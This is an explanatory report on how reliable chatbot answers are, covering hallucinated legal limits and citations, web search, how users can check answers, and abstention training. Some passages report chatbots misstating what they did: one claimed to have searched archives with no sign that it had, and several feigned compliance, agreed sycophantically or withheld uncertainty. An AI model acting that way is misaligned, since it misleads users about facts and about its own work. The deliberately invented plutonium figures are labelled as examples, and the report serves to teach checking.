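The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested chatbots on the kinds of questions people ask about government services, such as how to apply for universal credit, a UK welfare benefit. It compared the replies to more than 22,000 prompts with official sources. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, along with the openly available Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but quality varied considerably, especially on specialised or less common questions.

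The chatbots rarely indicated that they did not know something, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. Many replies were also long, and they made the important facts hard to find or added information that was not on the government websites, which created more opportunities for error.

Two of the errors resemble the wrong answers about plutonium. In one, Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent must have a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Someone who believed this could go to trouble and expense to meet a legal requirement that does not exist, much as a waterworks might try to meet the invented limit of 3.2 picocuries per litre.

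GPT-OSS-20B misstated the conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. It said that a carer could receive the allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died, and that receiving other benefits for the child would rule the carer out. Like the claim that plutonium has its own limit of 15 picocuries per litre in drinking water, this answer attached real legal terms to the wrong conditions. A reader who checked only that the benefit exists would miss the error.

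In the institute's tests, smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones at lower cost, so the results do not support a simple rule that larger models are safer. But the tested models were well behind the leaders of autumn 2026, and Computer Weekly reports no overall error rate, so the findings are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect than to how often they occur.

In an audit published in the medical journal BMJ Open in 2026, researchers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek ten questions in each of five health categories. They judged 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) to be problematic. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* reports that almost 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots did better on questions about vaccines and cancer than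 on stem cells and nutrition, and better on closed questions than on open-ended ones.

The newspaper's headline is too broad. The researchers deliberately wrote leading prompts to draw out bad advice, and the models were already old when the audit appeared. "Problematic" also covers more than factual errors. The result shows how those chatbots responded to leading questions, so it doesn't establish that half of all medical answers are misleading, let alone that half of the statements in them are false.

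Leading questions are common in real life. A person who has read that a diet cures a disease may well ask how to follow it, and the plutonium question is leading in a similar way. In the audit, only Meta AI refused to answer any questions, and it did so twice. No chatbot produced a complete and accurate list of references for any prompt, which fits Naboulsi's finding that models asked for citations often invent them.

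Each health category had only 50 answers, which is another reason for caution. In a random sample of that size, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Each chatbot gave only ten answers per category, so one different judgement would change its score in that category by 10 points.

### Estimating the risk for a legal limit

None of these tests scores numerical regulatory limits separately. AA-Omniscience covers law, but an overall law score is weak evidence of whether a model can distinguish a federal limit from a state standard, or a limit on total alpha radiation from a limit on plutonium. The Open Data Institute's questions were about official rules, but the reported mistakes were about eligibility and procedure, not concentrations.

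The evidence suggests that the plutonium question is riskier than an average factual question. Few people ask it, and the institute found that quality varied most on specialised and uncommon questions. It also has a false premise, and even Mythos Preview failed to reject false premises a fifth of the time. But multiplying these results would not give a valid error rate, because they come from different models and questions, and a model that rejects a false premise about one subject may accept one about another.

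A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask chatbots about the 94 drinking-water regulations on EPA's list and about contaminants missing from it, as in the plutonium example. They would need to grade the number, unit, jurisdiction and scope in each answer separately, and run each question with and without web search.

Such a test would need many questions to give a precise result. If the true error rate were 5%, a random sample of 94 questions would estimate it to within about 4 percentage points. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 460 questions.

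The same arithmetic applies to a user who checks a chatbot's answers on ten legal limits and finds no mistakes. A chatbot that is wrong on a quarter of such questions would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten correct answers can only rule out an error rate above about 26%. A hundred correct answers would lower that ceiling to about 3%, but only for questions of the same kind, so correct answers about contaminants that have their own limits would be little evidence of how the chatbot handles plutonium.

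## Does searching the web prevent invented claims?

Searching the web makes a chatbot's answers more accurate, but it does not prevent invented claims. In a 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews, about 91% of the summaries answered the question correctly, but more than half of those contained a claim that the linked passages did not support. A chatbot can also repeat errors from the pages it finds or misread accurate ones.

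### Correct, grounded and linked claims

A claim is correct if it is true, and *grounded* if the cited document supports it. A claim with a link may be neither correct nor grounded. This table pairs made-up claims with real documents.

| Claim | Linked document | Correct? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-emitting plutonium counts towards the 15 pCi/L limit. | IEER's 2007 notice, which lists the plutonium isotopes that the limit covers | Yes | Yes |
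| Alpha-emitting plutonium counts towards the 15 pCi/L limit. | EPA's list of concentrations for beta and photon emitters | Yes | No |
| Maximum contaminant levels apply worldwide. | LLMpedia's machine-written article, which gives the jurisdiction as "Worldwide" | No | Yes |
| The federal limit for plutonium is 3.2 pCi/L. | Section 141.66, which contains no such figure | No | No |

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a report on legal research tools, calls answers like the one in the second row "misgrounded". It argues that such answers may do more harm than invented court cases, because the cited source exists and looks authoritative.

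Whether a claim is grounded in its source can be a matter of judgement. Section 141.66 sets the alpha limit but doesn't mention plutonium, so it supports the claim in the first row only for a reader who knows that plutonium emits alpha particles. A strict checker could mark that claim as unsupported even when the link leads to the law itself.

### From the question to the cited answer

A chatbot that can search the web may still answer the question about plutonium in drinking water from memory, because the model first decides whether to search. In an informal test of 2025 models, described in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, Caulfield turned on web search for three versions of Claude and asked each to check a claim that misrepresented a drug trial. He saw no sign that any of them had searched, and all three endorsed the claim.

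If the model does search, a query such as "EPA plutonium limit drinking water" repeats the false premise that plutonium has its own limit. The query matches news reports and campaign pages that mention a limit "for plutonium" better than it matches the regulation, which doesn't contain the word "plutonium".

The search engine then ranks the pages, and a page can closely resemble the query without applying to the case. Stanford HAI describes this as a particular problem in law, where rules differ between places and change over time. One legal tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law after the US Supreme Court had overturned it. In the plutonium example, a page about Colorado's standard for rivers could easily rank above the federal rule.

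Next, the software selects passages for the model to read, and a passage can lose its context. The model might receive the figure of 0.15 pCi/L without the sentence that identifies it as IEER's proposal. Losing a date has a similar effect. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes an answer about bird flu in which Microsoft's Copilot stated that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006.

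When the model writes its answer, it can change the meaning of what it has read, for instance by stating IEER's proposal as law. The New York Times found a clearer misreading, in an article the Miami Herald also ran under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

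A chatbot can also mistake a lack of information for evidence that something is false. The chatbot Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A chatbot that retrieved section 141.66, which does not name plutonium, could make the same mistake and answer that plutonium is unregulated.

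Finally, when the chatbot attaches its citations, it could link the invented figure of 3.2 pCi/L to section 141.66, a real regulation that doesn't contain the number. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, call such links "ceremonial citations". In one answer to Yle, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article about the broadcaster for details of Pope Francis's election.

Chatbots sometimes invent the web address too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with web search made up 4.8% of the addresses they gave. The share was 10.7% for two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. It was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

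### The test of Google's AI Overviews

The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software entered SimpleQA's short factual questions into Google and saved each overview and the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer. A second model, built by Oumi for this task, checked whether the passages supported each claim.

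By early 2026, Google was using Gemini 3 to generate the overviews. The results for that version were as follows.

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |
| Total | 1,609 | 100% |

Of the 1,472 correct overviews, 842 (57%) contained something their links did not support. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it added a false detail. Oumi also counted individual claims, and about a third of the 4,876 lacked support.

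An answer can link to sources that don't reliably support it. Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

Gemini 3 was more accurate than Gemini 2, but the sources it linked to supported its claims less well. On the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both versions, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, and the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Times reported the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct overviews, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

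Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that each Gemini model's score on SimpleQA is within about three percentage points of its score on Google's corrected version. This addresses the complaint about errors but not the one about ordinary searches. Chatbots may be more or less accurate on everyday questions, such as a shop's opening hours, than on SimpleQA's obscure ones.

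The most striking number in the Times article is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that all searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), an article on Polish media research, cites experts who think Google may answer about 20% of searches with AI. That alone would reduce the estimate to about 10 million.

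The figures for unsupported claims also have limits. Oumi compared each claim with the linked passages, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the same page, though a reader who follows a link to a highlighted passage can reasonably expect to find the evidence there. Oumi checked its judging model by hand on only 25 correct overviews, and it sells tools for building such models.

### Citations in news answers and research reports

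In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That is too strong, because an accurate answer with no source could also count as having a significant problem. Sources were a problem in 31% of answers, and accuracy in 20%.

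Gemini raised the overall rate of sourcing problems. It had significant ones in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The four were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result, since each one asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU and BBC suggest that it was complying with the request only superficially.

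Some of the errors concerned the law. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the answers the BBC assessed itself, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. According to Markowska, a Polish replication presented in January 2026 produced results similar to the international ones. The chatbots have changed since then, and more people now rely on them for news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) puts the share who do at 10%, up from the 7% that the EBU and BBC cited in 2025.

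In a smaller test of chatbots' links, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month to list the five main news events in Quebec and give the exact address of an article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article. About one address in six (142) led to an article that matched the chatbot's summary.

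Leading models have since become much better at giving links that work. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models that could search the web. Among the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of each model's links worked, and at least 80% of its citations led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

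The paper calls this last measure "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited source supports the claim, so a true claim with the wrong source fails. The method may also be harsh, because it checks a citation at the end of a passage against all the uncited sentences before it, and a claim fails if the judging model gives an uncertain verdict.

### When the source is the problem

A chatbot can represent a page accurately and still mislead its user if the page is unreliable. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested this by publishing a blog post about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship, with himself as the winner. A day later, Google ranked him first among journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson replied that most examples like this involve searches people wouldn't make. The risk still applies to any subject that few pages discuss,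 because a single page can then determine the answer.

Businesses have stronger reasons than Germain to influence what a chatbot finds. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers put 540 queries to six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The commercial share ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama, so searching does not have to produce a high share.

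The study counted links and did not measure how many answers were false, but many of the linked businesses made unsupported claims about their treatments. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offered a behavioural therapy for autism rather than stem cells. The researchers had not asked about that therapy, and they believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results.

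An operator can use a language model to produce such pages cheaply, one for every question people are likely to type, worded to match the query. A search engine may then rank a page highly, and a chatbot may cite it. If someone publishes the chatbot's answer, later searches can turn up that page too.

AI-generated pages already seem to be common among chatbots' sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The estimate depends on the program's accuracy, and AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong.

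*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) examines what happens as the share of machine-written pages grows. In one experiment, machine-written pages were 67% of those available but more than 80% of those the search returned. The answers remained about as accurate as before. The researchers are concerned about a loss of variety, because several pages that seem to confirm one another may all come from similar models.

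The programmer Kyle Kingsbury took apart a page of this sort on his blog, aphyr. It is about uranium glass, which contains small amounts of uranium, and it belongs to a company that sells radiation detectors. According to the page, most pieces give off less than 10 microsieverts an hour, "far below" the recommended public limit of 1,000 microsieverts a year. (A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert.) The page compares an hourly rate with a yearly total. Over a full year, the hourly figure becomes

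10 × 24 × 365 = 87,600 microsieverts,

which is nearly 88 times the limit. The page also describes the hourly rate as comparable to natural background radiation, which in the United States is about 0.35 microsieverts an hour. Kingsbury adds that a dose depends on how close a person is to the glass and for how long, so an object has no single dose rate.

Even so, the page is probably right that uranium glass is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that people receive at most about 20 microsieverts a year from being near uranium drinking glasses. A reader who checked only that conclusion would find that reliable sources agree with it, and would miss the false numbers.

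Kingsbury suspects that a language model wrote the page, which has no named author and consists of short paragraphs under large headings. He does not prove this, and people write that way too. He also does not show that any chatbot has used the page. If one did, it could quote the figures accurately, link to a company that specialises in measuring radiation, and still be wrong by a factor of nearly 90.

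### How much search helps

A rough comparison suggests that search eliminates about two thirds of wrong answers to short factual questions. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and Kalai and colleagues got the same figure for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA. Oumi found that 9% of AI Overviews were incorrect. The true effect could be smaller, because Oumi assessed only questions for which Google produced an overview with readable links, and these may have been easier.

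Search also reduced errors in legal research, but not as much as early products promised. In 2024, some providers advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved documents before answering. Stanford researchers tested three of these tools on more than 200 questions and found that the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, which had no access to the documents. But Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI still gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's tool did so more than 34% of the time.

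The Stanford results were more encouraging for questions with false premises, which the tools generally handled well. However, one tool accepted that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, and invented a reason based on copyright law. Ginsburg had joined the majority.

Even when a correction is easy to find, a chatbot may not use it. From February 2026, Full Fact asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published its fact checks, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Some of the errors involved several models. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window corrected itself once the fact check was online. But five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Grok made the sixth, a new error, when it withdrew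 a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the results don't give an error rate. It also accessed the models through a channel for developers. OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Google added that its public website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. Full Fact had already published its corrections by then, so the retest does not show how the website would have answered before they appeared.

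Search can also make chatbots less likely to decline a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU and BBC. NewsGuard links the change to web search and says that false answers became more common. In the EBU and BBC study, chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

More searching does not necessarily mean that a chatbot's sources support its claims better. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools, from 2 to 150. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models lost track of which fact came from which page.

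For the plutonium question, search should help most to prevent an invented figure, such as 3.2 pCi/L. It does less to stop a chatbot from mistaking a real figure on a web page, such as IEER's proposal or Colorado's standard for rivers, for the federal limit.

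## How can a user check an answer?

The most reliable way to check an answer is to open the original source, such as the text of a regulation, and compare each claim with it. Asking the same chatbot again or a different one is quicker and reveals some mistakes, but a false answer can pass both checks. In a large collection of recorded conversations, users questioned or disputed fewer than three in ten of the answers they could have checked.

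### Why people accept answers

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user's next message asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. Some of those users may have checked elsewhere, but the records don't show web searches or clicks on links.

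Few of the answers contained anything a user could check. About 32% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. A program detected the references to authorities, and a small manual check suggested that a third of its matches were false. Even after correcting for this, answers that referred to an authority outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1. The records may also lack some links that users saw.

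An explanation can make people trust an answer whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw a model's replies to difficult factual questions and then chose between two possible answers. The researchers varied whether the reply was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Each person answered eight questions, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a later study that reused the design.

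When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, participants answered 17.2% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's replies, whether those were right or wrong. They also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Since explanations make replies longer, this comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the length.

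Other experiments found that confidence can rise without much gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small, and predicting a model's behaviour is a different task from judging a fact. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people became more confident after seeing a model's answers, especially when the answers came with the model's stated confidence.

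The style of an explanation may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Chatbots often display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 500 people. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The other four also read cards about specific risks. The cards varied in whether they focused on health and whether they explained how the risks arise. They lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the warnings helped anyone spot a false answer.

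Lower trust does not necessarily change behaviour either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

### What an unchecked answer can cost

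A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him against his will. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. For three months he had replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

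*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the patient's doctors, says he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, but inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They thought the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and said that context mattered, but didn't give a specific health warning or ask why they wanted to know.

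Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* nevertheless states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap for his diet. If the doctors' guess is right, the man took a true statement about chemistry and applied it to food. Confirming that bromide can replace chloride would not have protected him, because he also needed to check whether the statement applied to food.

Lawyers who don't check a chatbot's legal references can be sanctioned. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It had 168 entries in July 2025 and, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), 2,334 by November 2026.

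The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the later figures may grow as he finds more rulings. He mainly credits better AI tools for the decline, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings contained invented references that courts missed.

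The penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the database in October 2026, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a monetary amount above $1, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204. These amounts include fines and orders to pay legal fees.

Courts have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that contained a nonexistent appeal decision and excerpts of legislation that were made up, like the section on plutonium. A law clerk had used an AI tool for the draft. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction and had the case assigned to another judge.

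Checking that a source exists would catch only about half of AI errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the non-profit Free Law Project's free citation search shows whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. A later court may also have overturned the case.

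### Checking the plutonium answer

The same approach works for a regulation. Suppose a chatbot says that the US limit for plutonium in drinking water is 3.2 pCi/L, under section 141.68 of Title 40. A user can check this as follows:

1. List the claims that could be wrong. Here they are the substance (plutonium), the number (3.2), the unit (pCi/L), the jurisdiction (US federal law), the legal status (an enforceable limit) and the source (section 141.68). The answer gives no date, so it implies that the limit is in force now.
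2. Find out whether such a rule exists before looking for its value. EPA's list of national drinking-water regulations has no entry for plutonium, which already contradicts the answer. It has entries for alpha and beta emitters, however, so a general rule may apply.
3. Open the official text directly instead of relying on the chatbot's summary or link. Part 141 of Title 40 contains the drinking-water regulations. It has no section 141.68, but its table of contents leads to section 141.66, on radionuclides.
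4. Search that text for the number and the substance. Neither "3.2 pCi/L" nor "plutonium" appears there. Since the law may use a broader term, search for "alpha" and "beta" too.
5. Read what each limit applies to. The 15 pCi/L limit covers the total from most alpha emitters, including most forms of plutonium. Plutonium-241 falls under the dose limit for beta emitters.
6. Convert the units and compare the number with other official figures. The invented limit equals about 0.118 Bq/L, which matches neither the EU's 0.6 Bq/L nor Colorado's 0.15 pCi/L. The chatbot has therefore not just attached the wrong country or unit to one of those figures.
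7. Check the date of the official text and look for later amendments.
8. If no official text contains the figure, treat it as unsupported, however plausible it looks.

The date matters because an official document can still circulate after its advice has been withdrawn. According to an article republished by NDTV, the British government issued pamphlets during the First World War that advised people to eat rhubarb leaves, which can be poisonous. It withdrew the advice, but during the Second World War it found a stock of the old pamphlets and sent them out again. People reportedly died or became ill both times.

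Failing to find a figure does not always prove it is false. The evidence is strong for plutonium because EPA's list covers every national drinking-water regulation, and section 141.66 shows which general limits apply. A web search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence. If a local rule has no complete public list, the user may have to ask the agency that enforces it.

### How much checking is enough

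The effort should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *H* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × H > k.

Suppose 10% of answers to such questions are wrong and a check catches 80% of the errors. A ten-minute check is then worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than 10/(0.1 × 0.8) = 125 minutes. Someone settling a friendly argument can skip the check, but a journalist who might have to publish a correction probably can't.

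A severe harm justifies checking even when an error is unlikely. Three weeks in hospital is 504 hours. If there were only one chance in 1,000 that an answer would lead to such a stay, and a check caught 80% of those cases, the check would save an average of

0.001 × 0.8 × 504 ≈ 0.4 hours,

or about 24 minutes. That counts only the lost time, not the suffering or the risk of lasting injury. A few minutes spent reading about the safety of sodium bromide would easily have been worthwhile.

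When the stakes are high, a user may need to do more than look up the rule. A waterworks manager should read the regulation and also confirm the limit with the regulator, because applying it correctly may depend on sampling methods and exemptions. The federal limit does not apply to a family's private well, and even a correct figure would not tell the family what is in its water. The family needs a laboratory test and advice from a health department.

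A user rarely needs to check every sentence and can start with the claims that would change their decision if false. If one of those turns out to be invented, the rest of the answer deserves more suspicion.

### Shortcuts

People often try to check an answer by continuing the conversation, most simply by asking "are you sure?" The chatbot then has to judge its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers to multiple-choice questions, presented either as the model's own reply or as coming from the user. All the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, and their confidence was then a worse guide to whether the answer was correct.

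A specific question can work better. Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, asked ChatGPT for one of his old posts and ten related ones, with web addresses. He checked three of the suggested posts and found none existed. When he asked ChatGPT whether each one existed, it said no. It also claimed to have searched his archives thoroughly, but the conversation doesn't show that it did. A chatbot's explanation of a mistake is also generated text and can contain new inventions.

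A chatbot that changes its answer may only be agreeing with the user. One of Murphy's readers described a conversation in which ChatGPT said that 2024 was not a leap year. When challenged, it repeated the mistake at length, and it accepted the correct answer only after the reader supplied it. The correction would not have helped someone who didn't already know the answer, and a user who insisted on a wrong answer might get the same agreement.

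Asking for sources helps if the user opens them, because an invented section number is easy to catch by looking it up. But when the model answers from memory, the request can produce false references, as Naboulsi's experiment showed. With web search, most links work, though the page may not support the claim. Another of Murphy's readers checked an article's citations and found that they often contradicted it. The article's writer admitted that ChatGPT had supplied them and that he had not checked them. It is safer to ask for the exact sentence that supports a claim and search for it in the official text.

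Tests by Tan and colleagues showed that a second chatbot can expose a mistake that only the first one makes. If two chatbots disagree about a limit, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look it up. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have taken the same error from the same web page.

Several chatbots can also omit the same important point. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the salt question to four chatbots, and none repeated the bromide error. He was concerned about what their answers left out, which a reader could not see. Similarly, Willison says that following the references in an AI research report catches most invented claims but does not reveal facts that the search missed.

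A user can ask again in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the chatbot then gives a different limit for plutonium, it was probably guessing. If it gives the same limit, it may be repeating a consistent error. The finding about models' confidence in their own answers suggests that it would also help to present the claim as another person's. The question should also drop the false premise that a separate limit exists. For example, the user can replace "What is the limit?" with "Does US federal law set a separate limit for plutonium in drinking water?", which lets the chatbot answer no.

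Caulfield recommends follow-up prompts that make a chatbot re-examine the evidence. A user can ask for the evidence for and against a claim, for the facts, misconceptions and hype about it, or for the latest information and how it changes the answer. He tried the first prompt on the supposed photograph of Shirley Slade, which Google's AI mode sometimes misidentified. The new reply first described the evidence as mixed, but then concluded that the photograph was not genuine.

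That is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the method works. The method is most promising when a chatbot has repeated a web page's mistake and better evidence is available online. Asking for the latest information could also catch an outdated claim about PFAS limits. For plutonium, a useful question would be "What is the evidence for and against plutonium having its own federal limit?" Asking for evidence about the 3.2 pCi/L figure could backfire, because there is no evidence for that number and the chatbot might invent some.

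## What can developers do to reduce invented claims?

Model developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Developers who build products with the model can withhold doubtful answers, or let the chatbot state only what appears in an approved source. Each of these measures also blocks some correct answers. For a narrow subject such as drinking-water limits, the safest option is probably to have the chatbot look up the answer in a well-maintained table of legal texts, so that the number doesn't come from the model's memory.

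### What a confidence threshold gains and costs

In an invented example, one system answers all 1,000 questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A second system uses the same model but shows an answer only if the estimated chance that it is right exceeds a threshold. It answers 850 questions, 780 of them correctly. In the last row of the table, each error loses 3 points, the penalty that goes with a 75% threshold.

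| | Answers everything | Uses a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 780 |
| Wrong | 200 | 70 |
| Withheld | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 20% | 8.2% |
| Score with no penalty | 800 | 780 |
| Score at 3 points lost per error | 800 − 600 = 200 | 780 − 210 = 570 |

The threshold removes 130 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for an error is more than 20/130, or about 0.15 points. The benefit depends entirely on which 150 answers the system withholds. If it withheld 150 at random, it would lose about 120 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Its error rate would stay at 20%, and its score would fall to 680 − 510 = 170.

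### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward in reinforcement learning. For each training question, the software samples several replies, scores them, and makes the model more likely to give the replies that scored above the group's average. The usual scheme gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1, and training doesn't favor either over the other.

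TruthRL gives 0 for an abstention. The average in the same group is now −0.5, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. In a group with one right answer and one abstention, the average is +0.5, so the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The reward therefore favours abstaining mainly on questions that the model fails to answer correctly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. R-Tuning is an older method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could not answer before the training.

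| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

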